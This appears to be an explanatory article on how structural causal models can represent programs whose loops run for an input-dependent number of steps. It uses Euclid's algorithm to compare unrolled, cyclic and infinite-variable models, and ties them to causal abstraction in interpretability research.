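# Causal models of programs with unbounded loops and data-dependent halting

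## What is a causal model of a program, and what is it for?

A causal model of a program lets a reader work out what the program does on a given input and what it would do if someone changed one of its values during the run. Most such models are structural causal models, which researchers in economics, medicine and machine learning also use to represent cause and effect. A structural causal model has a fixed list of variables, but many programs contain loops whose number of steps depends on the input and has no fixed limit. These programs are awkward to represent in a structural causal model, so researchers have proposed both extensions of the formalism and replacements for it.

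### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one equation per variable that gives its value from the values of others. Take three variables A, B and R, where R holds the remainder after dividing A by B:

- A = 48
- B = 18
- R = A mod B

A solution assigns a value to every variable so that all the equations hold. The only solution of this model is A = 48, B = 18, R = 12.

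An intervention replaces the equations for some variables with fixed values and leaves the other equations alone. If someone fixes B to 20, R becomes 8 and A stays at 48. If someone fixes R to 5, A and B keep their values of 48 and 18, even though 5 is not the remainder. This asymmetry makes the model causal. In the model, the equation "R = A mod B" makes R depend on A and B and not the other way round, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it constrains all three numbers together.

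*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives these definitions in general form. There, the equations determine the direction of dependence. X depends directly on Y if changing Y while holding every other variable fixed can change the value that the equation for X yields. The basic kind of intervention fixes only finitely many variables, which does not limit small models like this one but will matter for larger ones.

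A model is acyclic if no variable depends on itself through a chain of others. A finite acyclic model always has exactly one solution, because one can start from the variables that depend on nothing and compute the rest in order. A cyclic model may have no solution or more than one. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, X equals 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false, while Y is true exactly when X is at most 5. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false; if Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true, so the model has no solution. If the second equation instead makes Y true exactly when X is greater than 5, the model has two solutions. Programs raise this problem quickly, because a loop that computes r from b and then b from r appears cyclic.

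### The running example

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. As a program it needs one loop:

```
while b ≠ 0:  r := a mod b;  a := b;  b := r
```

The sign ":=" means "store the value on the right in the variable on the left". Any number that divides both a and b also divides the remainder r, and any number that divides b and r also divides a. Each pass through the loop therefore leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. The remainder is always smaller than b, so b shrinks with every pass until it reaches 0. The loop then stops, and a holds the greatest common divisor.

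The pairs (a, b) after each pass, for two different inputs, are as follows.

| Passes completed | Input (48, 18) | Input (21, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (48, 18) | (21, 13) |
| 1 | (18, 12) | (13, 8) |
| 2 | (12, 6) | (8, 5) |
| 3 | (6, 0), answer 6 | (5, 3) |
| 4 | | (3, 2) |
| 5 | | (2, 1) |
| 6 | | (1, 0), answer 1 |

The smaller numbers take twice as many passes. The numbers 13 and 21 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, ..., each the sum of the two before it), and the number of passes grows without limit for neighbouring pairs further along the sequence. Every run on whole numbers ends, but no single number of passes is enough for all inputs, so a fixed finite set of equations cannot represent the loop.

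### Why anyone wants a causal model of a program

Philosophers want a causal model of a program to explain what makes it true that a physical system runs that program, rather than merely giving the same answers. An early proposal was that a system runs a program if some mapping takes the system's successive physical states to the program's successive states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that if one may choose the mapping freely, one can nearly always find one, and then every rock runs every finite automaton (a simple abstract machine with finitely many states). A usual reply is to consider more than a single run. For example, a device that gives 9 for 3 and 3 multiplies only if it would also have given the right product for other inputs.

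*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring that interventions on the system's parts systematically change its later states. A device that stores a long table of greatest common divisors would pass an input-output test for every pair in the table. But nothing inside it would correspond to the variable b in Euclid's algorithm, so nobody could change b partway through a run and see the later steps change accordingly.

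Applying a condition of this kind requires knowing what interventions on the program would do, which a list of inputs and outputs does not settle. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that any claim of implementation presupposes some causal reading of the program, whether or not anyone spells it out. They point out that programmers already rely on such readings when they debug, since they look for the variable whose wrong value caused the wrong output. Others, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation.

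Interpretability researchers are the second group with a use for these models. They try to find out what computation a trained neural network performs. In one sense they already know every causal fact about the network, because they have all of its weights and can recompute every activation, but they lack a description at the level of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues worry that without a precise standard, interpretability will produce "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the network's workings. They also see an advantage over studying brains or economies, because an experimenter can measure and set any internal value in a neural network exactly.

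Researchers currently use this approach. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. It represents both Llama and the candidate algorithms as causal models, then compares the effects of matching interventions on each. *Parasite Features* (2026) also starts by pairing a network with an algorithm it might implement, and refers readers elsewhere for models with cycles. Asiaee (2026) writes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that distributed alignment search, which learns where a given variable is located in a network, has made such comparisons practical for large language models.

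### When one model abstracts another

To compare a program with a physical system, one writes a causal model of each: a high-level model H of the program and a low-level model L of the system. An exact transformation is a pair of maps between them. The first map, τ, turns a complete assignment of values to the low-level variables into an assignment of values to the high-level ones. The second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The two maps together form an exact transformation if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

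τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the low-level model after the intervention i, and "Solve" gives the solutions of a model. On the left, one intervenes on the system and translates the outcome into the terms of the program. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then works out its effects in the program. The two results must be equal. The equation also covers ordinary runs, since supplying an input amounts to fixing the input variables. ω need not cover every low-level intervention, but every high-level intervention under consideration must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention.

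An exact transformation can still scramble the variables. The usual remedy is to build τ and ω from an alignment, which divides the low-level variables into separate groups, with one group for each high-level variable and a leftover group for variables the high-level model ignores. For each group except the leftover one, the alignment also includes a map from the joint values of the group to a value of the matching high-level variable. Applying these maps group by group determines τ and ω. If the resulting pair is an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

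Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a small logic circuit. Its inputs are four bits, A1 to A4. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. The circuit therefore outputs 1 when both pairs match or neither does.

The low-level model is a neural network with thirteen variables. Four inputs, X1 to X4, feed four hidden units:

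- H1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- H3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

Write d1 for H1 + H2, which is the size of the difference between X1 and X2, and d2 for H3 + H4. Four more hidden units compute quantities from d1 and d2, and the output unit combines them into Y = max(0, |d1 − d2| − 0.99·d1 − 0.99·d2). (The paper prints the two weights of 0.99 without the minus sign, and with that sign the network goes wrong when both pairs are mismatched. The corresponding formula in Geiger and colleagues has the minus.)

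The alignment looks like this:

| High-level variable | Low-level group | Map |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | X1 to X4, one each | same value |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is at most 0, otherwise 0 |
| none | the other four hidden units | ignored |

The maps for the hidden units apply only to values that some input produces, so the pair (H1, H2) can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1).

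On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so d1 = 1, d2 = 0 and Y = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. The circuit gives the same output, since B1 = 0 and B2 = 1 make C = 0. If we keep this input but fix H3 and H4 to 0 and 1, d2 becomes 1 and Y falls to 0, which translates to C = 1. The matching intervention in the circuit fixes B2 to 0, and since B1 is also 0, C is again 1. Y depends only on d1 and d2, each of which can only be 0 or 1, so there are four cases to check for the output, and the two models match in all of them. The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

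The network itself produces the values 0 and 1 for H3 and H4 on the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Fixing a variable to the value it would have had on a different input is called an interchange intervention. Interpretability researchers use these interventions heavily, partly because they set each group only to values that the network can normally reach. When the match between the two models is imperfect, researchers report the share of interchange interventions on which both models give the same output.

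Geiger, Harding and Icard use this relation to define what it means for a system to implement a program. On their account, a system implements a program if the program's causal model is a constructive abstraction of the system's, possibly after a change of variables at the low level. Whether this account is right, and how free the change of variables may be, is disputed.

### Two ways to intervene on a program

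In the circuit, each variable takes one value per run, so "fix B2 to 0" has one meaning. In Euclid's algorithm, the variable b takes four values in succession on the input (48, 18), so an instruction to fix b might mean fixing it at one step or throughout the run.

A single-step intervention sets a program variable at one step and lets the program overwrite it afterwards. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, define interventions this way for models in which each variable's next value depends on the previous values of others. Their main example is the soft error, in which a cosmic ray or radioactive decay flips a bit in memory without damaging the hardware. The program then continues under its usual rules from the corrupted state.

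A held-throughout intervention fixes a program variable for the whole run and ignores every later write to it. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), defines it as an operation that turns one program into another. The new program first stores the chosen values. Then, before each instruction, it checks whether the instruction would write to a fixed variable, and if so, it skips only the write and carries out the rest of the instruction. Ibeling and Icard, in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018), also hold values fixed for the entire run.

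The two kinds of intervention can give different answers even when they set the same variable to the same value. Without intervention, the program turns (48, 18) into 6. Suppose a single-step intervention sets a to 48 after the first pass, so that the state is (48, 12) instead of (18, 12). In the next pass, the remainder is 0, the program moves 12 into a, and it stops with the answer 12. If we instead hold a at 48 throughout, the first pass again leads to (48, 12) and the second remainder is again 0, but the program cannot move 12 into a, so it stops with 48.

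Gladyshev and colleagues observe that a finite list of single-step interventions can hold a variable at a chosen value for any finite number of steps, but not forever. For lasting changes such as software patches, they suggest a separate operation that changes the rule for a variable instead of its value. If a run has a known maximum length, a finite list is enough because it can cover every step. Euclid's algorithm has no maximum run length that covers all its inputs, and some interventions prevent it from ever halting.

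It isn't obvious what to write in place of H for Euclid's algorithm, as it was for the logic circuit. The model would have to represent runs of every length, determine the result of each intervention it allows, and still correspond to a machine with a finite number of parts. Does any causal model meet these requirements for a program whose input determines how long it runs, and can it support the claim that a physical system runs that program?

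## Why can a fixed finite set of equations not represent a while-loop?

Most definitions of a structural causal model allow only finitely many variables. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, require a finite list of variables but let each one range over an infinite set, such as the whole numbers. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, review a stricter standard definition, under which each variable also has only finitely many possible values. Under the stricter definition, a model of Euclid's algorithm could not accept all whole numbers as inputs. The looser definition allows those inputs, but its models still cannot represent the loop.

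### The argument

The state S_k is the pair (a, b) after k passes through the loop. The claim is that no acyclic structural causal model with finitely many variables can represent every run of Euclid's algorithm if each state in a run must be the value of a separate variable.

Suppose a fixed acyclic model with N variables could represent a while-loop. A chain of dependence is a list of variables in which each one depends directly on the one before. No variable can appear twice in a chain, because it would then depend on itself, so no chain contains more than N variables.

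The Fibonacci numbers begin F_1 = 1, F_2 = 1, F_3 = 2, and each later one is F_(k+1) = F_k + F_(k−1). If F_k is larger than 1, dividing F_(k+1) by F_k leaves the remainder F_(k−1), so one pass of the loop turns a pair of neighbours into the previous pair. The pairs step down to (2, 1), which the next pass turns into (1, 0), ending the loop. The input (F_(n+2), F_(n+1)) therefore takes exactly n passes.

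A run of n passes has n + 1 states, S_0 to S_n. Each state after S_0 depends directly on the one before, because the program copies b into a, so changing b after one pass changes a after the next. The states therefore form a chain of n + 1 variables. A run of N passes needs N + 1 variables, one more than the model contains. For example, a model with seven state variables has enough for the input (21, 13), which takes six passes, but too few for (34, 21), which takes seven.

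One variable cannot represent two states of the same run, because a solution gives each variable a single value and no two states are equal, since b gets smaller with every pass. The definition of "acyclic" in Peters and Halpern's review allows the order of dependence to vary with the context (the values of the variables set from outside the model). Reordering the variables for different inputs doesn't help, though, because every order contains the same N variables.

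The argument holds however complicated the equations are, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the state after each pass is a variable one can intervene on. Without that assumption, a single equation could give the right answer for every input. The assumption distinguishes the loop from a lookup table, which also gives every answer but has no variable b to change partway through a run.

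Ibeling and Icard (2019) make a similar demand in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*. They observe that theoretical work on causal models nearly always assumes a fixed, finite set of variables. They consider a radar screen that shows blips from an unknown number of aircraft. Someone might ask whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100. They think a single model should be able to answer such questions, without a new set of variables for each. In Euclid's algorithm, the unknown number is the number of passes through the loop.

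The model can still be kept finite by limiting the inputs, giving up access to the individual passes through the loop, or allowing cycles.

### Unrolling the loop up to a bound

If the inputs have an upper limit, so does the number of passes. Take a ≥ b and look at the numbers in a run from last to first. The last number before the final 0 is at least 1. If there is more than one pass, the number before that is at least 2, and every earlier number is at least the sum of the two that follow it in the run. The smallest possible values are therefore 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and a run of ten passes has to start with a at 144 or more. For inputs below 100, nine passes are enough. (If a is smaller than b, the first pass only swaps them, which adds one.)

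Unrolling gives each program variable a separate copy for every step of the run. With nine passes, the variables are a_0 to a_9 and b_0 to b_9. The inputs fix a_0 and b_0, and the other eighteen variables have these equations:

- a_(k+1) = a_k if b_k = 0, and b_k otherwise
- b_(k+1) = 0 if b_k = 0, and a_k mod b_k otherwise

The cases with b_k = 0 handle runs that end early by copying the final state forward to all later steps, which is known as latching. On the input (48, 18), the loop ends after three passes with a_3 = 6, and latching copies the 6 forward to a_9, where one reads the answer.

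This model is acyclic, and one can intervene on any step. But it is only one of a series, and each new limit on the inputs calls for another model:

| Both inputs below | Most passes, for a ≥ b | Input that takes this many | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | (8, 5) | 10 |
| 100 | 9 | (89, 55) | 20 |
| 1,000 | 14 | (987, 610) | 30 |
| 10,000 | 18 | (6765, 4181) | 38 |

The number of variables grows slowly, so this is a small problem in practice. More seriously, limiting the inputs does not limit how long the program can run after an intervention. On the input (89, 55), the state after eight passes is (2, 1). If a single-step intervention then changes b to 3, the program continues through (3, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 0) and returns 1 after eleven passes. The model stops at step nine and incorrectly returns a_9 = 3. Adding more steps only postpones the problem, because another intervention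 near the end of the longer run can extend it again.

Latching also causes a smaller error. For the input (48, 18), setting b_7 to 5 restarts the loop from (6, 5) and gives a_9 = 1, although the program stopped after three passes. Adding a variable at each step to record whether the program has halted would prevent this.

The two equations above are a finite description of the loop, whatever the number of steps, but they are a rule for writing down models. Dynamic Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models of systems that change over time, use the same kind of rule. *Causal Programming* (Brulé, 2019) describes how a template for two neighbouring time steps, together with a starting distribution, generates a model of any chosen length T. The template yields a joint distribution over the variables only once someone has chosen T, and removing the limit on T results in a model with infinitely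 many variables.

### One equation for the answer

A much smaller model has three variables, A, B and G, and one equation for the output:

G = gcd(A, B)

It is finite and acyclic, and it gives the right answer for all whole numbers. It also gives the right answer when someone intervenes on A or B.

This model comes from marginalizing the unrolled one, which means removing some variables, described by Bongers and colleagues as a "black box", and connecting the rest directly. If the remaining variables always determine the removed ones, one can solve for the removed variables and substitute the result into the other equations. Acyclic models always meet this condition. Bongers and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the smaller model gives the same results as the original for every intervention on the remaining variables. It therefore preserves the causal relationship between the inputs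 and the output but no longer represents the steps between them.

Because of that loss, the single-equation model cannot represent Euclid's algorithm in particular. Another program could compute the same result by starting at the smaller of its two inputs and counting down until it reaches a number that divides both. On (48, 18) it tries the thirteen numbers from 18 to 6, while Euclid's algorithm needs three passes. Both programs have the same single-equation model, as does a table of greatest common divisors.

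Keeping the nine unrolled steps and adding a final equation, G = gcd(a_9, b_9), combines the two approaches. The combined model gives the right answer for every input and every single-step intervention during the first nine passes. In the example above, where the unrolled model stopped at (3, 2) and gave 3, the final equation gives gcd(3, 2) = 1. This seems to be the best of the finite acyclic models, and it would be good enough for many purposes. However, it represents the tenth pass differently from the ninth, although the program runs both in the same way, and it puts all the later passes inside one equation.

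### One variable for the whole run

Another option is to keep every step but store them all in one variable. Let T be the complete list of states, so that on the input (48, 18)

T = (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6), (6, 0)

One equation computes T from the inputs, and another gives the answer as T's last entry. T can take infinitely many values, which Bongers and colleagues' definition allows. Geiger and colleagues define an operation of this type, called variable merge, which replaces a group of variables with one variable whose value records all of theirs.

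The list preserves all the information about an ordinary run, but an intervention now has to replace the whole list. Suppose someone wants to know what happens if b becomes 5 after the first pass. The correct list is (48, 18), (18, 5), (5, 3), (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 0), and the answer is 1. Setting T to this list requires working out every later step first. The model would also allow T to be set to (48, 18), (7, 7), (1, 0), which follows no rule. It has no equation relating one entry to the next, so it cannot determine how changing one entry affects the later ones.

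Geiger and colleagues also study operations that turn a variable's old equation into a new one, which are more general than ordinary interventions. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number and leaves the others alone, and a similar operation could edit a single entry of T. But they point out that these digit edits are equivalent to ordinary interventions on a different set of variables, one for each digit, with no limit on the number of digits. Editing entries of T would likewise bring back one variable per pass. Later entries would also stay unchanged after an edit, unless further equations tied each entry to the one before.

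### Equations with cycles

The program's text contains only one a and one b, and the loop reuses them on every pass. A cyclic model copies this by letting the two variables depend on each other. Brulé calls such a model "shorthand" for one unrolled over time, and says researchers generally use cyclic models to study the equilibrium of variables that change over time.

A direct transcription of the loop would be a = b and b = a mod b. These equations have no solution. If b is not 0, then a equals b, the remainder is 0, and b has to be 0 after all. If b is 0, the remainder is undefined. Latching repairs this:

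- a = a if b = 0, and b otherwise
- b = 0 if b = 0, and a mod b otherwise

The solutions are now exactly the pairs (g, 0). These are the loop's fixed points, meaning states that another pass would leave unchanged. There are infinitely many of them, and the equations cannot determine which one the program reaches because they do not contain the starting values. The program reaches (6, 0) from (48, 18) and (1, 0) from (21, 13), but both pairs solve the same equations, and so does (7, 0), which the program reaches from neither input.

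The program reaches the right fixed point for its input because each pass leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. One could build this fact into the model by replacing the equation for a with a = gcd(A, B), where A and B are the inputs. But this gives the single-equation model again, in which the loop plays no part in computing the result.

Geiger and colleagues get the same kind of model when they abstract bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. Their high-level model is cyclic, and any sorted list is a solution. They say that abstraction generally creates cycles, even when the original model has none.

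Bongers and colleagues show when this problem arises in cyclic models. The equations for a group of variables determine that group if and only if they have exactly one solution for every value of the other variables and almost every value of the random background variables. A model is "simple" if this holds for every group of its variables. For example, the equations x = y/2 and y = x/2 + 3 form a cycle, but the model is simple, and its only solution is x = 2, y = 4.

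Simple models keep most of the advantages of acyclic ones. Every intervention leads to a unique result, or a unique probability distribution if there are random variables, and the model remains simple after interventions and marginalization. Models outside this class lack these guarantees, and an intervention can leave a solvable model with no solution.

The latched loop is not a simple model. When b is 0, the equation for a reduces to a = a, which any number satisfies, so the other variables do not determine a's value. Bongers and colleagues call this a self-cycle and prove that simple models have none. Their guarantees for simple models therefore do not apply to the loop.

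The latched equations still give the correct result for some interventions that hold a variable fixed throughout the run. For example, fixing a at 48 leaves (48, 0) as the only solution. This is correct because the program, when it cannot overwrite a, ends at (48, 0) from any starting value of b. The model cannot represent an intervention at a single step, because it does not distinguish steps.

More general cyclic models do not solve the problem of the missing input. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that at equilibrium, "set this variable to this value" can be ambiguous. His example is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain:

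- outflow = inflow
- outflow = drain area × √pressure
- pressure = gravity × depth

If fixing the depth replaces the third equation, the pressure and outflow do not change, since the first two equations still determine them. If it replaces the first equation, the new depth changes the pressure, which changes the outflow. Mooij's models remove the ambiguity by naming the equation that an intervention replaces. In Euclid's algorithm, though, naming an equation does not specify when "set b to 12" happens or how long it lasts. Mooij also has to assume that each group of equations that must be solved together has exactly one solution. He notes that the structure of the graph does not guarantee this, and the latched loop violates it.

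Ibeling and Icard give a more general reason to doubt that cyclic equations can replace a program: a process that generates values step by step cannot always reproduce what the equations imply. They accept, however, that such equations can describe the equilibrium of some underlying process. Brulé proves that in general no algorithm can compute the equilibrium, at least for networks that mix continuous and discrete variables.

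### Runs that give no answer

If someone holds b at 5 throughout a run of Euclid's algorithm, the condition b ≠ 0 is always true, so the program runs forever without giving an answer.

A finite acyclic model gives every variable a value even when the loop would never halt. Bongers and colleagues prove that interventions never introduce a cycle, so the model still has exactly one solution afterwards. Peters and Halpern stress that this depends on having finitely many variables. In the nine-pass model, fixing all of b_0 to b_9 at 5 results in a_9 = 5. The nonzero b_9 shows that the run is unfinished, but nothing in the model's final state shows whether it will eventually halt. In the run on (89, 55) with b changed to 3 after the eighth pass, b_9 was also nonzero, and that run halted two passes later.

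The single-equation model can avoid the false answer if G has an extra value that stands for "no output". But for some programs, no algorithm could then compute the equation for G.

Whether a cyclic model has a solution does not correspond to whether the program halts, as Euclid's algorithm shows. The direct transcription of its loop has no solution, although the program halts on every input. With latching, and with b fixed at 5, the equations have exactly one solution, (5, 5), but the program never halts, because it reaches that state after one pass and then repeats it forever.

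## What changes when the model has infinitely many variables?

Without a limit on the number of steps, the unrolled model has a copy of each program variable for every step t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. It covers every input, and one can intervene on every pass through the loop. But some properties that finite acyclic models have automatically, such as having exactly one solution, depend on further conditions.

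### The loop with a copy for every step

For Euclid's algorithm, A_t and B_t are the two numbers after t passes. A halting flag H_t is 1 if the program has stopped by step t and 0 if it is still running. The inputs fix A_0 and B_0, and the other variables have these equations:

- H_0 = 1 if B_0 = 0, and 0 otherwise
- A_(t+1) = A_t if H_t = 1, and B_t otherwise
- B_(t+1) = B_t if H_t = 1, and A_t mod B_t otherwise
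- H_(t+1) = 1 if H_t = 1 or B_(t+1) = 0, and 0 otherwise

Once the flag is 1 it stays at 1, and latching copies both numbers forward to all later steps. (The equations also need a value for A_t mod 0, but this case comes up only if someone sets a flag to 0 by hand. The convention a mod 0 = a will do.)

Suppose the input is (48, 18) and a single-step intervention sets B_1 to 7 instead of 12.

| Step t | Actual run: (A_t, B_t) | H_t | With B_1 := 7: (A_t, B_t) | H_t |
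|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (48, 18) | 0 | (48, 18) | 0 |
| 1 | (18, 12) | 0 | (18, 7) | 0 |
| 2 | (12, 6) | 0 | (7, 4) | 0 |
| 3 | (6, 0) | 1 | (4, 3) | 0 |
| 4 | (6, 0) | 1 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| 5 | (6, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The run now halts at step 5 instead of step 3 and returns 1 instead of 6. The variables for steps 4 and 5, which hold only copies in the actual run, now hold numbers that the program needs to reach its answer. A model with only the three passes of the actual run would have stopped at (4, 3) and returned 4.

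The flag also prevents the late restart that latching allowed in the nine-pass model. Setting B_7 to 5 leaves A_t at 6 because H_6 is already 1. But H_3 is computed from B_3, so setting B_3 to 5 keeps that flag at 0, and the program continues from (6, 5) through (5, 1) to (1, 0) and returns 1. If B_4 is set to 5 instead, H_3 is already 1 and the answer is still 6.

An intervention that holds a program variable fixed for the whole run now has to set infinitely many variables. To hold a at 48, for example, we set every A_t to 48. On the input (48, 18), B_t then takes the values 18, 12 and 0, and the answer is 48, the same answer the program gives when it cannot overwrite a. The basic interventions of Geiger and colleagues fix only finitely many variables at a time, so they cannot hold a program variable for a whole run in this model. Ibeling and Icard do not restrict interventions to finitely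 many variables.

### Acyclic models with two solutions

To solve a finite acyclic model, one starts from the variables that depend on nothing. An infinite model may not have any. Peters and Halpern give an example with variables that can be 0 or 1:

X_1 = X_2, X_2 = X_3, X_3 = X_4, ...

Suppose each variable is either 0 or 1, and the equations are X_1 = X_2, X_2 = X_3 and so on. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, yet the model has two solutions, one with every variable at 0 and the other with every variable at 1. If the equations ran the other way (X_2 = X_1, X_3 = X_2 and so on) and someone set X_1 from outside, there would be only one solution.

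An infinite acyclic model can also have no solution, as Yablo's paradox shows. Let X_i be 1 exactly if every later variable is 0. If some X_i were 1, every variable after it would be 0. But then X_(i+1) would have only zeros after it, so it would have to be 1. Every variable must therefore be 0. That leaves X_1 with only zeros after it, so it must be 1, a contradiction.

Peters and Halpern add an example whose outcomes are hard to work out. Each X_i is half of X_(i+1) if X_(i+1) is even, and 3X_(i+1) + 1 if it is odd. This is the rule from the Collatz problem, a famous puzzle in number theory, applied along an infinite chain of variables.

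A dependence relation is well-founded if it has no infinite backward chain of causes. Every path from an effect back through its causes then ends, though there need not be a longest path. Peters and Halpern point out that a model with a well-founded dependence relation has exactly one solution. If two solutions differed at a variable X, they would also have to differ at some variable that X depends on, then at some variable that this one depends on, and so on forever, which would form an infinite backward chain. At least one solution exists because one can work forward from the variables that depend on nothing.

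Geiger and colleagues allow infinitely many variables and state that an acyclic model has a single solution. But the chain X_1 = X_2, X_2 = X_3, ... is acyclic and is solved by giving every variable the same value, whatever that value is. Their statement therefore needs well-foundedness as an extra condition. The model of Euclid's algorithm meets this condition because every backward path moves towards step 0 and ends there.

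The uniqueness argument also assumes that X is determined by the variables it depends on. This can fail if dependence is defined by changing one variable at a time, as it is by Geiger and colleagues and by Peters and Halpern. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, Y is 1 exactly if infinitely many of the variables X_0, X_1, X_2, ... are 1. Changing a single X_i never changes Y, so by this definition Y depends on none of them, even though together they determine its value. Now suppose each X_i is also 1 exactly if infinitely many of the X's are 1. No variable depends on any other by this definition, so the model is well-founded, but it again has two solutions, all 0 and all 1.

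One way to avoid this problem is to list each variable's parents explicitly and let its equation use only those parents. Wu, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) do this for networks of random variables in *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming*. They regard well-founded graphs as the natural extension of finite acyclic graphs to the infinite case and prove that a network on such a graph determines exactly one probability distribution.

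No finite set of causal claims can show that a model is not well-founded. Ibeling and Icard consider an infinite list of claims. The first is that X_1 would be 1 if X_2 were set to 1, and 0 if X_2 were set to 0. The second says the same about X_2 and X_3, and so on. Any finite part of the list is true in some model that has a first variable, but the whole list is true in no well-founded model. Their axioms for causal reasoning are therefore complete only for finite sets of assumptions. In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2021) also find that the usual axiom for acyclicity has to be strengthened when there are infinitely many variables. Ibeling and Icard prove that deciding whether a causal claim is true in at least one model is still NP-complete, which is no harder than in the finite case.

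Programs are easier to handle here than many physical systems. In continuous time, the state at any moment depends on the states at earlier moments, and there is always another moment in between, so infinite backward chains are unavoidable. Peters and Halpern consider dividing time into short, equal steps, but object that the modeller must then choose the step length and justify new approximate equations for each system. They prefer to drop the equations and specify the outcome of each intervention directly. A program already runs in discrete steps, starting from a first one. But the problem returns if one uses continuous time to model the machine that runs the program.

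### A time for every variable

Ibeling and Icard include the order of dependence in the definition of a model. Their models have a countably infinite set of variables (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ...), an equation for each variable, and a time map that assigns a natural number to each variable. The equation for X may depend only on variables with earlier times, meaning that if two assignments agree on all of those variables, the equation must give X the same value for both. Because this condition considers the earlier variables together, it rules out the example in which every X_i depends on whether infinitely many of the X's are 1.

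One solves such a model by computing all the variables at the earliest time, then those at the next, and so on. Each variable gets its value after finitely many rounds, so the model has exactly one solution. In the model of Euclid's algorithm, A_t and B_t can have time 2t, and the flag H_t can have time 2t + 1. H_t needs the later time because it depends on B_t.

Several variables, even infinitely many, can share a time. Ibeling and Icard need this for the radar example, which they take from *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005). BLOG is a language for probability models in which the number of objects is unknown and has no upper limit. Researchers call such models open-universe, and *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) still uses the term for reasoning without complete knowledge of which objects exist.

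A simple model of the radar screen might have these variables, with the random elements as further inputs:

| Variable | Meaning | Time |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of aircraft | 0 |
| P_k | position of the k-th aircraft, or "undefined" if there are fewer than k | 1 |
| D_k | whether the radar detects the k-th aircraft | 2 |
| M | number of aircraft the radar misses | 3 |

The model has a P_k and a D_k for every k, so the same model works for any number of aircraft. Setting N to 101 and checking whether M is at least 1 shows whether the radar would miss any of 101 aircraft. Raising N by five shows what five more aircraft would have changed.

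M can depend on any D_k, so it has infinitely many possible causes, but for a given N its equation uses only the first N of them. BLOG models often have this feature. *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (2012) describes BLOG models as defining networks that may be infinite and have edges that are active only in certain contexts. In Euclid's algorithm, the edge from B_t to A_(t+1) is likewise active only while H_t is 0.

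The conditions so far allow equations that no algorithm can compute. Ibeling and Icard call a model computable if one algorithm computes all of its equations and another computes its time map. They picture an assignment as an endless tape with one filled square for each variable. The algorithm for the equations receives this tape and the name of a variable X, reads the squares it needs, and outputs the value that the equation for X gives. It must finish for every X and for every tape that some algorithm could fill in.

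Every computable structural causal model has exactly one solution and remains computable after any intervention that an algorithm can describe, including "set every B_t to 5". The model of Euclid's algorithm is computable because each equation uses at most three other variables and simple arithmetic. Ibeling and Icard prove that computable structural causal models are equivalent to a certain class of programs. They warn that it may be undecidable whether one variable influences another in a given model, because this depends on what happens under every possible intervention.

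In one special case, each variable depends only on variables at the time just before its own. If a model of this kind is computable, and X influences a variable Y more than one unit of time later, then X also influences some variable at a time in between, which in turn influences Y.

The proof changes the variables one at a time until a change affects the result. This works because an algorithm that halts has read only finitely many squares of the tape. For the same reason, no computable equation can test whether infinitely many variables are 1, so defining dependence one variable at a time causes no problems in computable models.

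### The missing output variable

In the nine-pass model, one reads the answer from a_9. No single A_t can do this in the infinite model, because for every t there are runs that have not finished by then. It is tempting to add a variable G for the final output:

G = A_t for the first t with H_t = 1, and "none" if every H_t is 0

The model remains well-founded with G added. Every backward path from G goes to some step t and then back to step 0, so each path is finite, although the paths can be arbitrarily long. Wu and colleagues explicitly allow a variable to have infinitely many parents as long as every chain of ancestors is finite. The model still has exactly one solution.

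In Ibeling and Icard's models, however, G would need a natural number as its time. Each B_t influences the next, so the times of B_0, B_1, B_2, ... keep increasing. Since G depends on all of them, its time would have to be larger than all of theirs, and no natural number is. M in the radar model doesn't have this problem because all the D_k can share the time 2.

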